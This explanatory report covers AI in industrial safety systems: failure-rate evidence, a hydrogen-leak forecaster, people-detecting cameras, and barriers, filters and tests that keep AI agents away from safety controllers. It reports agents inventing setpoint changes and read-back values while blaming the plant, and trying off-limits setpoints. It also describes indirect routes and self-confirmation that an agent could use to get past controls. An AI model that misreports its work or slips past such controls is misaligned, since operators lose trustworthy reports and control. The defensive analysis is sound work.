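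The system must also stay the same. Retraining resets the count because the new model can fail in cases that the old one handled correctly, and the old successes can't be used to tell which cases those are. If an AI retrained every day, as the chiller program of Luo and colleagues did, each version would have at most 24 hours of experience at each plant. At a single plant, 24 hours without a failure supports only a claim of less than one failure every eight hours. Regression tests can show that the new model still handles the old test cases, but those cases no longer count as fresh evidence if the developer used them to choose the model.

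Conventional safety software does not pass this test either, since nobody runs a trip program for 30 million hours before installing it. Adler and Klaes point out that the standards apply their numerical failure targets only to random hardware faults. Engineers trust the trip program mainly because they can read it. They cannot read most neural networks in that way, so the argument for trusting a network has to rely far more on test results.

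Operating experience could supply some of the missing evidence. IEC 61508 has a "proven in use" route for existing products, and IEC has revised the annex on it for the third edition. TR 5469 suggests adapting the idea to AI. The owner would need records of the conditions of use, a failure history good enough for the target, and an analysis showing that the new application does not differ in a dangerous way. The failure history would have to cover just as many hours or demands as testing would.

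### A hydrogen-leak forecaster

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) apply TR 5469 to an AI that would help operators during bunkering, when a ship takes on compressed hydrogen from the shore. Hydrogen is invisible and odourless, and burns at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically when a sensor detects 4%. The shutdown is costly and disruptive, so the team wants the AI to warn operators early enough for them to reduce the flow or turn on the ventilation instead.

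The system first uses seven small neural networks to estimate the size of the leak from 29 sensors, during the first 10 seconds after one of the sensors detects hydrogen. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts the hydrogen concentration throughout the space, with a range of uncertainty. The forecast takes seconds, whereas a detailed simulation of the gas flow takes hours.

The team classed the forecaster as level D. It receives copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings and displays advice, but cannot operate anything. The shutdown system has its own conventional logic and has to meet its SIL without relying on the AI.

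The data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen released into a channel 5.8 metres long. Six of the simulations reproduced experiments, which leaves 26 distinct releases. They yielded about 182,000 sensor readings, but readings from the same release are not independent. The final test used 14,694 readings from four releases. Even if a forecaster got all four completely right, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was no higher than 53%.

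The leak rate estimate was off by an average of 0.052 grams a second, for leaks of up to 1.27 grams a second. The headline error for concentration, about 1.8 percentage points, assumes the forecaster is given the true leak rate. With its own estimate, as in real use, the error was 2.5 points, more than half the distance from clean air to the 4% limit. The average includes concentrations as high as 28%, so the error near 4% may be smaller.

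The uncertainty ranges were cautious, since those meant to contain 95% of the readings contained 99%. However, they averaged about 13 percentage points wide, so an operator might often get a range that includes both harmless and flammable concentrations. Flehmig and colleagues reasonably prefer this to narrow ranges that are wrong, which an earlier version of their model produced. Wide ranges could still lead operators to act on every warning or to stop paying attention.

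The networks made their worst errors on the largest leaks, severely underestimating those above 1 gram a second, where the team had little data. These underestimates lower the forecast when the danger is greatest. The design includes a check on the incoming data and a monitor for unfamiliar conditions, but the team has not fully developed either. A ship's tank connection space would have active ventilation and more obstructions than the test channel, so the model would need retraining before use there. The team calls its results a proof of concept and accepts that learned models cannot reach the failure rates that safety functions require.

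Level D seems right for a ship whose risk calculation relies only on the automatic shutdown. It is harder to defend if the owner also counts on operators to notice a leak and stop the transfer by hand, because a falsely reassuring forecast could delay them. Level C would be more accurate in that case. The owner can avoid the problem by claiming no risk reduction from the operators, or by requiring them to act on the raw sensor readings whatever the forecast shows.

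### Cameras that detect people near machines

Detecting people is probably the most attractive use of AI in a safety function. A camera with a trained model can detect someone who climbs in around a light curtain, and it can distinguish a worker from a pallet. Adler and Klaes give the example of a robot arm that works beside people. A permanent speed limit makes the arm safer but less productive, while a system that detects people could slow it only when somebody is near. They warn that if standards leave no place for AI, machines that would have made work safer may not reach the European market.

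In that example, the robot is allowed to move fast when the camera detects nobody nearby, so a missed person can be injured. This is level A1. Suppose workers approach the robot 10 times an hour and the function needs SIL 2, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The camera may then miss no more than 1 approach in 10 million. The best rate that Adler and Klaes give for typical models, 1 error in 1,000, is 10,000 times too high. A camera takes many images during each approach, so it can recover from missing a person in one of them. But if the cause is an unusual posture or reflective clothing, it may miss that person in all of them.

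Instead of fixed tables, Adler and Klaes propose an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and states every assumption. For an infrared camera, one assumption is that a worker's body heat is detectable through clothing, which might mean restricting what people wear. A list of techniques would leave such assumptions hidden. However, the method relies heavily on the assessor's judgement. Even a well-written argument can omit a critical condition, such as the presence of bicycles in a yard where the developer expected only pedestrians.

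The arithmetic is much easier when the camera only adds to a conventional device. Suppose a worker climbs into a press from the side once a year and the light curtain never detects it. A camera that detects nine out of ten such entries reduces undetected entries to an average of one every 10 years. The camera needs no SIL, provided the owner claims no risk-reduction credit for it and does not remove the curtain.

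False alarms limit how sensitive the camera can be. A camera that checks 10 images a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly detects a person once in 100,000 checks, the press stops needlessly about three times a shift, and staff may look for ways to switch the camera off. Requiring three detections in a row would prevent many of these stops but add 0.2 seconds to the response. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers another 32 centimetres in that time, so the camera has to watch a wider area.

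For robots, a similar division of work gives much of the benefit that Adler and Klaes describe. A certified laser scanner could stop the robot whenever anything comes within the distance the robot needs to stop safely from full speed. The AI would watch a larger area and slow the robot before people get that close, so that the scanner seldom has to act. If the camera misses someone, the scanner stops the robot and the owner loses some production. The robot still has to stop when a pallet enters the scanner's zone, but that is a small drawback compared with having to prove that the camera misses fewer than 1 person in 10 million.

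## Keeping AI out through networks, controllers and permissions

A camera that slows a robot can stay outside the safety function only if it cannot change the settings of the laser scanner that stops the robot. The owner has to block that access. The table lists the available barriers from strongest to weakest, starting with having no cable connection and ending with a sentence in the AI's instructions.

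| Barrier | What it stops | Who can undo it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | Every command sent over a network | Anyone who can plug in a cable, laptop or modem | Somebody adds a link and does not record it |
| One-way gateway | Every command sent back through that link | Someone who rewires it | A second link carries data the other way |
| Separate safety network | Commands from the ordinary control network | Whoever manages the equipment between the two networks | A firewall rule for a one-off job stays in place |
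| Key switch or write-protect jumper | Changes to a program or to settings | Someone at the cabinet, usually with a key | Staff leave it in the wrong position |
| Controller access rights | Changes by accounts without permission | An administrator, often from another computer | The AI runs under a person's account |
| Allowlist at a gateway | Writes to unlisted points through that gateway | Whoever configures the gateway | The AI has another route to the controller |
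| Instruction in a prompt | Nothing reliably | Anyone who can edit the prompt or give the model text to read | The model misreads or ignores it |

Undoing the strongest barriers usually takes a person at the equipment, but the weakest can be undone through software, which an AI agent can operate. A safety network with its own cables and switches protects nearly as well as having no connection at all. If it shares them with the control network, its protection depends on the firewall's password. An instruction such as "never touch the fire dampers" is still worth including because it reduces the number of commands that the real barriers have to block.

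### No connection and one-way gateways

*Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the US nuclear industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes critical safety systems that either have no network connection (an air gap) or sit behind hardware isolation devices. An air gap blocks even an AI that only needs to read data, and it lasts only until somebody adds a connection. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, warns that an unsecured radio link inside a plant may not appear on any network diagram.

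A one-way gateway, or data diode, lets data leave the plant but not enter it. A typical diode has a light source at the plant end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other end, so no software setting can reverse the flow. The plant copies its measurement archive through the diode to a second archive outside, where the AI can read it. During a cyber attack, staff can cut every other connection and keep this one, so people outside can still see what the plant is doing.

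A data diode guarantees only the direction of the data, so an AI that receives the data can still give an operator bad advice. The diode also rules out any AI that has to write setpoints, so a supplier may suggest adding a second diode for the return path. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern" if software on the plant side has to process the incoming data, because the protection then depends on that software again.

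Owners should be careful with products described as "outbound only". NCSC recommends that connections start from inside the plant, so that outsiders find no open port. However, a controller that opens a connection to a cloud service also receives the replies, and a reply can contain a setpoint. Owners therefore need to know which way data can travel as well as which side opens the connection.

### Zones and conduits

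IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones. *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* explains that parts of a plant with the same security level can form a zone. Unlike a safety integrity level (SIL), which measures reliability, a security level measures resistance to attack. Zones exchange data through conduits, which ISA defines as groups of communication channels with common security requirements.

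Part 3-2 of the series (ISA, 2020) has a specific requirement to separate safety-related equipment. An owner who cannot separate that equipment has to treat the whole shared zone as safety-related. An AI server on the same network segment as a safety controller would then need the same protection as the controller, and moving the server is usually cheaper.

Suppose a chemical plant puts its AI server, basic process control system (BPCS) and safety instrumented system (SIS) in separate zones. The conduit from the AI to the BPCS allows the AI only to read data and change 12 listed setpoints. The conduit between the BPCS and the SIS lets readings out of the SIS but blocks all traffic into it, so even an AI that took over the whole BPCS could not reach the SIS. That protection disappears if engineers load SIS programs from a workstation in the BPCS zone, because the conduit then has to let programs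 into the SIS.

A firewall can enforce the 12-setpoint rule if it inspects the contents of each message and can tell a read from a write. Some firewalls also check the size of the new value, which is a form of command filtering. NCSC points out that a firewall has to decrypt encrypted messages before it can inspect them. An attacker who takes over the firewall could read and alter the plant's commands.

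The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies less on the equipment between zones. Its *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2007) requires the protection to be inside the safety system and to keep working whatever errors occur outside. A wrong firewall rule would then be a nuisance, but it would not disable a reactor trip. This was the first issue of guidance for reactors, and few chemical plants or buildings meet such a strict standard. It is still a useful model for any owner whose safety controller accepts messages from elsewhere.

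### Key switches and the Triton attack

Many controllers have a physical key that determines what other computers can change. *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* (2021), from the industrial security company Dragos, describes the key positions on Triconex safety controllers, including Stop, which halts the control program.

| Triconex key position | New values from outside | New program from outside |
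|---|---|---|
| Run | Refused, unless the running program opens a window for them | Refused |
| Remote | Accepted | Refused |
| Program | Accepted | Accepted |

The same key position can mean different things on different makes of controller. On Rockwell's Logix controllers, an engineer can edit the program from a workstation while the key is in Remote and the equipment is running. An AI agent on that workstation could do the same. A site rule that only bans leaving the key in Program would therefore protect the Triconex program but not the Rockwell one. Even with the key in Run, an ordinary PLC normally has to accept setpoints from operator screens, so the key keeps an AI from changing the logic but not from sending a bad setpoint.

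In 2017, malware known as Triton compromised Triconex safety controllers at an industrial plant, and the plant shut down unexpectedly. According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, the malware needed access to the safety network and a key in the Program position. Dragos concludes that the attack would have failed if the key had been in Run. The key switch was a strong barrier that needed no new equipment, but somebody had left it in Program. Although no AI was involved, an AI agent with legitimate access to the programming workstation could have changed the safety logic without malware.

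After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on the manufacturer's advice to lock controllers in cabinets, never leave them in Program mode, and remove the key and store it securely. The manufacturer also advised showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is turned to Program. Dragos recommends sending such alarms to operators because they know whether maintenance is planned. It also prefers putting the alarm's logic in the controller, since scripts on an operator screen are easier to alter.

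Network separation is still necessary when a safety controller's key switch is set to Run. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* reports that the key does not protect the add-on network modules of some safety controllers. Some keys physically break a circuit, while others only provide a signal that software reads. For reactor safety systems, the NRC accepts a key that opens the data circuit or interrupts it through hardwired logic, but does not accept disconnection by software.

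A write-protect jumper does a similar job on a smaller device, such as a pressure transmitter. It is a small connector or switch on the circuit board that blocks changes to settings, including calibration, while readings continue. It suits sensors that feed a trip, because staff seldom need to change them. A technician who moves the jumper to recalibrate a sensor can easily forget to move it back, and unlike a key switch, the jumper may have no alarm to signal this.

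### Writing to a safety controller

Rockwell Automation's *HMI Considerations in Safety Systems* sets out the steps required to change a safety setting while the controller is running, for example when a plant switches products. The operator's screen sends the new value to two places in the controller's ordinary memory, using a separate command for each. The controller copies both values into its safety memory and checks that they match and are within range. The screen then shows both stored values, and a trained operator compares them and confirms the change by hand. The safety function may use the new value only after this confirmation.

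This procedure protects well against a typing error or a corrupted message, but poorly against an AI agent that can operate the screen, since the agent could enter the value, compare the copies and press "confirm" itself. An owner with such an agent on site could require confirmation from a button wired to the controller, which software cannot press.

Rockwell Automation allows unrestricted reading of data from the safety system, because reading does not change what the system does. But it warns against the fastest read rates, since too much communication can slow the controller and cause a needless trip. An AI that needs every sensor value several times a second should read them from an archived copy. The NRC is stricter about incoming data. It says a reactor's safety channel should receive nothing from outside its own division (one of several redundant sets of safety equipment) unless the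 data support the safety function, and a separate processor should handle the communication.

### Requests in place of commands

An outside optimiser can also influence a plant without any write access, by sending requests that the plant's own software checks and carries out. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, calls its version of this "verification of request". Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, demonstrated it with a water tank that has an inlet valve, an outlet valve and a level sensor. The outside program could read the tank's data but had no permission to write. When it asked to close the inlet, the request went through five steps:

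1. **Authentication and authorisation.** The plant's server checked who had sent the request and whether that program was allowed to send it. The only requests available were to open the inlet and to close it.
2. **Verification.** The server tests a request against yes-or-no rules that the plant owner has written.
3. **Mapping.** A second server translated "close the inlet" into a new value for one particular valve.
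4. **Acceptance.** That server checks whether the plant is ready, for example whether the necessary staff are present. The tank needed nobody.
5. **Mapping verification.** The server checked whether the change made sense at that moment. It refused to close the inlet if the water was below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum levels.

If any change in a request is impossible, the plant rejects the whole request, which prevents an AI from opening one valve when a second valve that should open with it is stuck. The servers log each step and report progress to the sender, but they do not reply to a failed login. The recommendation was still a draft when Pakala and Diedrich wrote. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* announces the final version and adds that the feedback does not reveal how the plant works internally.

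Unlike with an allowlist of writable points, the AI never handles valve addresses in this arrangement, so it cannot send a good value to the wrong valve. The plant's own mapping can still go out of date, just as an allowlist can. The checks also apply only at the moment of the request. For example, if the tank's limits are 20 and 80 centimetres and the inlet closes when the water is at 51, an open outlet could soon bring the level down to 20, and ordinary control would have to respond.

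Verification of request may not involve a person, because NAMUR wants plants to automate the acceptance step as far as possible. An owner who wants an operator to approve each change has to add that requirement. The example of one tank with two kinds of request shows that the sequence can work, but it doesn't show how well anyone could write the rules for a refinery with thousands of valves. The method still seems the best choice for optimisers run by outside companies, because the plant owner keeps every write permission.

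### BACnet's 16 priorities

Buildings have a simpler way to rank commands. Siemens' *Desigo System BACnet Secure connect* (2025) estimates that about 70% of commercial systems use BACnet, the protocol mentioned in the smoke-control example. A BACnet output, such as a fan's speed, has 16 command slots, ranked from 1 (highest priority) to 16. According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, slot 1 is for manual life-safety commands, slot 2 for automatic ones and slot 8 for a human operator. An owner can give the AI an unassigned slot, such as 14.

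The equipment follows the filled slot with the lowest number. Writing the special value NULL to a slot empties it, which releases the command. If all 16 slots are empty, the equipment uses a default value, which is 50% for a fan here.

| Event | Slot 2 (fire) | Slot 8 (operator) | Slot 14 (AI) | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI slows the fan | Empty | Empty | 40% | 40% |
| Operator responds to a complaint about stale air | Empty | 70% | 40% | 70% |
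| AI slows the fan again | Empty | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Fire alarm sounds | 100% | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Fire system writes NULL | Empty | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Operator writes NULL | Empty | Empty | 30% | 30% |
| AI writes NULL | Empty | Empty | Empty | 50% |

When the operator releases the fan, it drops to 30%, although it was running at 40% when the operator took over. The AI had changed its command during the override, and the change had no visible effect until the release. Operator screens should therefore show the commands waiting in the lower-priority slots.

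If the AI shared slot 8 with the operator, each new command would overwrite the previous one, regardless of who sent it. Slot 6 enforces minimum on and off times, so an AI at slot 14 cannot switch a compressor on and off too quickly, but an AI at slot 3 could. A command that specifies no priority goes to slot 16, so if the AI's software sometimes leaves out the number, releasing slot 14 will not clear all of its commands.

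### The gaps in the priority system

An AI that crashes cannot write NULL to clear its command, and nothing in the priority scheme makes an old command expire. If the AI fails on Friday evening with 30% in slot 14, the fan will still be running at 30% when people return on Monday, and a schedule that writes to slot 15 or 16 cannot speed it up. A small program in the fan's controller can solve this by checking for a regular signal from the AI and clearing slot 14 when the signal stops. The default speed then has to be adequate for an occupied building.

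The other gap is more serious, because a priority number ranks a command without proving who sent it. Siemens notes that ordinary BACnet has no authentication, so owners protect it with firewalls and separate networks. On the protected network, an AI with the wrong number in its configuration file could write at priority 1 and outrank the automatic fire command. It could also clear that command by writing NULL to slot 2, as an energy program designed to clear forgotten overrides might do during a fire. Listed smoke-control equipment may have its own protection, but an ordinary fan controller may not.

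Priorities also apply only to what BACnet calls commandable properties. The OPC Foundation's *Terms used from BACnet standard* gives the present value of an output as an example. Other settings may have no priority slots, and the motor drive's speed cap, which defeated the smoke sequence in the floor-8 example, could easily be one of them.

### Identity and access tokens

BACnet Secure Connect, an extension to BACnet, required each device to have a digital certificate before it could join the network. But every device that joined had the same authority, so a room thermostat could command whatever the main workstation could. ASHRAE, the American engineering society that publishes BACnet, has since added Addendum cp (ASHRAE, 2024), which lets a controller check the sender and decide what each device may do.

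A device's certificate now contains its identity number, which an attacker cannot change even by taking over the device. To send a protected command, an AI's computer asks an authorisation server for an access token. The token specifies the computer, the controllers it may command, the kinds of change it may make and, if the owner wants, a start and end time. The server signs the token, and the AI's computer sends it with each command. The controller then checks the signature, any time limits, the sender and the permission. A stolen token does not work from another device, because that device's certificate contains a different identity number.

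Owners can also store the same rules in the controller, for devices that cannot send tokens. ASHRAE defines nine standard permissions. "Adjust" covers setpoints and "control" covers everyday commands, and an AI might reasonably have both. "Override" covers commands at priorities high enough to block normal control, so withholding it could keep the AI out of slots 1, 2 and 8. An AI also should not have the permissions for configuration, installation or changing the access rules.

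This would close the identity gap, with some limits. The standard permissions apply to a whole controller, not to single points. If one controller holds both an office temperature setpoint and the pressure setpoint of an isolation room, an AI with the "adjust" permission could change both, unless the manufacturer has defined a narrower permission. Identity also belongs to a device, not a program, so an AI installed on the main workstation gets all the workstation's rights. When a token expires, the AI can no longer issue new commands, but the expiry does not clear its last command from slot 14.

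Few buildings are likely to have these features soon. ASHRAE SSPC 135's *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published* (2024) identifies the change as protocol revision 29, but in June 2025, Cimetrics' *BACnet Protocol Implementation Conformance Statement* (2025) declared revision 24 for a commercial software kit for building BACnet products. The newest test package from the BACnet Testing Laboratories (BTL), published in November 2026, covers revisions up to 27, according to BTL's *Test Documentation*. Newer products may need extra interim tests.

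Certification will not force manufacturers to catch up quickly. Under the *BACnet Testing Laboratories Testing Policies* (2026), a new product needs to meet only BACnet revision 18, which dates from 2016. From January 2027, new products will need to meet revision 23. A revision must be in a test plan for at least four years before it becomes compulsory, so revision 29 cannot be required before 2031. Products that are already certified can keep their certificates. A buyer who wants these features should ask for them by name and meanwhile put the AI behind a gateway with an allowlist.

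### Indirect routes

An owner can block an AI's direct connection to a system and still leave it a way to make changes there, most simply through a shared account. If the AI logs in as an operator, it has all of that operator's rights, and the log records its changes under a person's name. Each AI needs its own account with only the permissions for its task. It should never hold an emergency "break-glass" account, which bypasses normal security. NCSC wants any attempt to use such an account to trigger the most serious alarm.

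AI can also gain access through suppliers' remote connections. NCSC gives the example of a contractor who connects to an undivided plant network to service one machine and can reach every other device on it. If the contractor's support staff use an AI agent, it can reach the same devices, and the plant's owner may not know the agent exists. NCSC recommends routing all such connections through one monitored gateway and opening them only while they are needed.

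AI-written controller code is harder to notice than a command sent directly by an AI, because once an engineer loads it, the program runs with the controller's own rights and no AI command passes through a gateway. A reviewer can list every point that the new program writes to and compare that list with the old program's. Any new point should need the same approval as a change to the allowlist.

An AI can also get one controller to command another. A BACnet schedule, for instance, can send values to equipment elsewhere in the building. An AI allowed to edit the schedule's list of targets could add a fan that it has no permission to control, and the fan would accept the schedule's commands because they come from a trusted controller. ASHRAE has a separate permission, called "bind", for this kind of change, and an AI should not have it.

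A supplier may add an AI feature to software that the owner already uses. A building management system can already write to thousands of points, so the feature may not need a new account or connection that would prompt a review. The NCSC advises owners to find out what components a product contains, because hidden ones can change what it connects to. A contract can require the supplier to announce AI features in advance and leave them off until the owner has assessed them.

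### Testing that an exclusion holds

In incidents and tests in 2026, AI agents reached systems that people had thought were isolated. These included a laboratory exercise described by Townsend (2026) in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. Owners therefore have to verify the configuration itself, not just the network diagram.

The most direct way to test a barrier is to attempt the changes it should block, using the AI's own computer and account. For safety equipment, engineers should do this on a spare controller or during a shutdown, never on a running plant. For ordinary equipment, they can write the value the point already has, so nothing moves if the barrier fails. In BACnet, they then have to write NULL to the same priority slot, or the test command will stay there.

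Each test session should include a permitted command, because if that fails too, the forbidden commands may have failed only because a cable was unplugged. Engineers should also read back the value after each attempt, since under ASHRAE's new rules a controller discards some kinds of forbidden message without sending an error. In a building with 3,000 points and 40 on the allowlist, a script that tries one write a second can test the other 2,960 in about 50 minutes.

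When the gateway refuses a command, the barriers behind it go untested. On the test bench, engineers can bypass the gateway and repeat the attempt to find out whether the controller's own access rights also work. They can also delete the instruction in the prompt, because a command that the AI declines to send never reaches the other barriers. To check how the system handles a crash, they can disconnect the AI while it has a command in slot 14 and time how long the slot takes to clear. Turning the key to Program during a shutdown should set off the operators' alarm.

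Testing cannot rule out a route that nobody thought to try, even if the system refuses thousands of commands. For reactors, NRC's reviewers therefore also study the system's configuration and software specifications, and sometimes its code. Owners of other facilities can at least list every account, connection and program that can reach an excluded system, and monitor the network for writes that should not occur. NCSC notes that staff may switch off monitoring rules during maintenance, so someone has to confirm afterwards that the rules are back on.

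The tests need repeating after any change to the AI's permissions, the firewall, the controllers or a supplier's access, and after updates to software that can write to equipment. If even one forbidden write succeeds, the owner should suspend the AI's write access until someone has found the route it took, because that route may also reach points the test did not cover.

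## Checking each command the AI is allowed to send

A command filter is software, independent of the AI, that accepts, limits or refuses each command the AI sends. It guards against mistakes at points the AI is permitted to control, which blocking access to forbidden points does not prevent. For example, an AI that may change a supply-air setpoint can still make the air far too cold, change the setpoint every ten seconds or overwrite a technician's adjustment.

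### The checks in order

*Narrow and Deep*, by Joo and Kim, gives the full sequence of checks for the industrial dry-room plant in Korea. The agent can write to the plant only through a filter that runs the same code every time. In the table, the 15°C to 21°C range and the 3°C cumulative limit are the plant's real limits for its supply-air setpoint. The other figures are illustrative.

| Check | Fault it catches | Example |
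|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | A command to the wrong equipment | The AI tries to change the fan when it may change only the air temperature |
| Permitted range | A slipped decimal point or wrong unit | 180°C instead of 18.0°C |
| Recent human action | The AI undoing a person's decision | A technician changed a setpoint ten minutes ago |
| Absolute limits | A permitted range that someone entered wrongly | The range for today's task runs to 31°C instead of 21°C |
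| Step size | A jump that upsets the equipment | 15°C to 21°C in one command |
| Hourly change | Small steps in quick succession | Six rises of 0.5°C in an hour |
| Cumulative change | A slow drift away from normal | A rise of 0.5°C every two hours, all day |
| Waiting time | A reaction to a change that has not taken effect yet | A second rise after one minute, in a room that takes hours to warm up |

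If the command passes, the filter writes the value to the controller and reads it back to catch a write that got lost or that another program immediately replaced. The read-back can't show that the equipment moved, because a controller will report a damper command of 50% even if the damper has come off its shaft. The filter logs every command, including those it refuses.

Three of the checks depend on what the AI did earlier, so the filter has to keep a record of past changes. If restarting the filter erases that record, the AI gets a fresh allowance after every restart. The record should therefore be in storage that survives a restart and that the AI cannot edit.

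The filter also has to be somewhere the AI can't bypass. In the coating machine described in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, the agent's commands take the same path as those from the operators' panels, so an interlock that stops an operator also stops the agent. The machine's developers have not tested this arrangement against deliberate attempts to break it. *APEXA* (2026) describes language-model agents that help run experiments at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays. Before any motor moves, server code checks the motor's limit switches and the move's target position, speed, size and duration. The developers tested these checks with four models from three companies to confirm that the checks work whichever model sends the commands.

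### Fourteen runs on a working plant

Joo and Kim tested their filter on equipment that several research groups use daily. In eight runs, the agent had to make the air leaving a test chamber slightly moister, with a dew point (the temperature at which moisture starts to condense) between −24°C and −21°C. It could change only the humidity setpoint, between 3% and 7%. In the other six runs, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6°C using only the supply-air setpoint, and any rise between 0.3°C and 0.9°C counted as success.

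Most of the runs used GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and some of the dew-point runs used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. The agents knew the goal but not which setpoint they could change or how far, so they had to work that out from the refusals. A program asked them to continue every ten minutes and put the original setpoint back at the end.

The filter refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for a setpoint that was off limits in that run: the chilled-water setpoint 11 times, the drying rotor's three times and the fan's once. Nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. Two more commands failed before they reached the filter because they were for setpoints that the plant does not open to software at all. During the runs, setpoints changed only through the filter.

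The 41% refusal rate overstates how reckless the agents were, because they were partly guessing at limits they did not know. Refused commands were also not necessarily dangerous. According to the plant's operating knowledge, the chilled water should be adjusted together with the supply air, so some of those 11 requests may have been good engineering. But an agent that knows a plant well will try to use everything connected to its goal, including equipment the owner wants it to leave alone.

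The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs reached it in about an hour. The other two temperature runs started on weekdays, when earlier experiments had left the chamber warmer than its usual resting temperature. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so Joo and Kim do not treat either as evidence of whether the target was achievable.

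These results are encouraging for a filter on ordinary setpoints, but the runs tested only part of it. The filter never had to refuse a value for being out of range or for coming too soon after the last one. Nobody sent the plant a command by hand during the runs, so the check for recent human action was never triggered. The hazards were also modest, because the AI could change only one humidity or temperature setpoint within a narrow range, and the likely worst outcome was a spoiled experiment. Results from one plant of this kind cannot show how well the filter would protect a chemical reactor.

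### Changes that never happened

The agents were better at controlling the plant than at reporting what they had done. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes and gave read-back values for four of them. It noticed twice that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant both times.

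Joo and Kim also compared the agents' factual statements with the evidence available to them at the time. With GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the statements in a run had no support. With gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data before every answer, the share was between 4% and 19%. Because gpt-5.6-sol was also the main judge, it assessed some of its own statements, but a second judge produced very similar figures.

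In two GLM-5.2 runs, the program included the current readings in every prompt and prompted the agent again whenever it answered without using a tool. The unsupported share was 31% to 38% in these runs, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without this help. The two runs were also shorter, which may explain some of the difference.

An operator who believed the false reports might have sent a technician to find a fault in equipment that was working properly. The filter's log had the correct history, and Joo and Kim conclude that plants should rely on the log instead of the agent's account. *APEXA* adds a guard that blocks any result from being displayed unless the software ran the call behind it. Such a guard would probably have blocked the invented read-back values, but it would not stop an agent from misinterpreting a real one.

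### Refusing, falling back or asking again

Neubauer and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 language-model control studies they reviewed used only simulated equipment, and that the prototypes had no formal constraint layer between the model and the equipment. They want limits set outside the model and independent sensors to monitor the result. Some newer studies do check commands, and they differ mainly in what happens after a command fails a check.

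In *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model sets heating and cooling temperatures for five zones of a simulated office every 15 minutes. Software rejects any answer with the wrong format, a value out of range or a heating setpoint at or above the cooling setpoint. Fixed rules then set the temperatures for that interval, and the model gets no second try. The software rejected 0.07% of decisions, or about one every two weeks of operation.

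That figure shows the model followed instructions, but it doesn't measure how well the building was run. In the simulated June week in New York, about 21% of the readings for occupied zones were outside the standard comfort range, and the setpoints in use at those times had almost always passed every check.

The software also sends the model the setpoints that took effect. Any filter that changes commands should do this, particularly when the controller learns from experience. Otherwise the controller will link the plant's response to a command the plant never received.

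Another approach is to tell the AI why its command was refused and let it try again. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested this on equipment faults in two simulated plants, a set of mixing tanks and a reactor with a cooling jacket. One agent chose a recovery plan and another chose the commands. A simulation ran the commands, and fixed rules checked the outcome against interlocks and operating limits. If the plan failed this check, the agents received the reasons and revised it. If they ran out of attempts, a fixed fallback policy took over.

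At the mixing plant, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in 51. These totals seem to include 10 runs per model without a fault, because the results for the individual faults add up to 50 and 41 out of 50. At the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Runs that ended in the fallback counted as failures, so these failures do not mean that the reactor was in danger. Both models are well behind current ones.

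Retrying corrected slips better than misunderstandings. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4.1-mini found safe setpoints every time, typically after two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four of ten runs and never recovered in a run that needed a correction. When the main pump at the mixing plant was failing, GPT-4o-mini often turned it on even though the chosen plan did not use it. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to the equipment its plan requires, in effect an allowlist that changes with the plan.

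Replacing a rejected command also takes time, and the equipment keeps running in the meantime. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested a language model that had to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. While the model worked on a replacement for a rejected command, the heaters kept following the previous one, and the readings it was using went out of date. Its answers took an average of 34 seconds with the real heaters and 12 seconds with a simulation. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 was off by an average of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a conventional controller.

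After a fixed number of attempts, that system applied the best command it had, even if the checks had rejected it. Switching to a fallback controller would be safer. The experiment also suggests that the language model should not predict whether its own commands are safe. In one comparison, the model's temperature forecast was too high by 0.09 degrees after 3 seconds and by 3.3 degrees after 30 seconds.

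### A trusted controller in reserve

Refusing a command leaves the previous one in force, and that command may already be moving the plant toward an unsafe state. The Simplex architecture pairs the untrusted controller (here the AI) with a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a switch selects which of the two controls the plant.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. Checking whether a list is in order is easy. If the fast program's answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always right.

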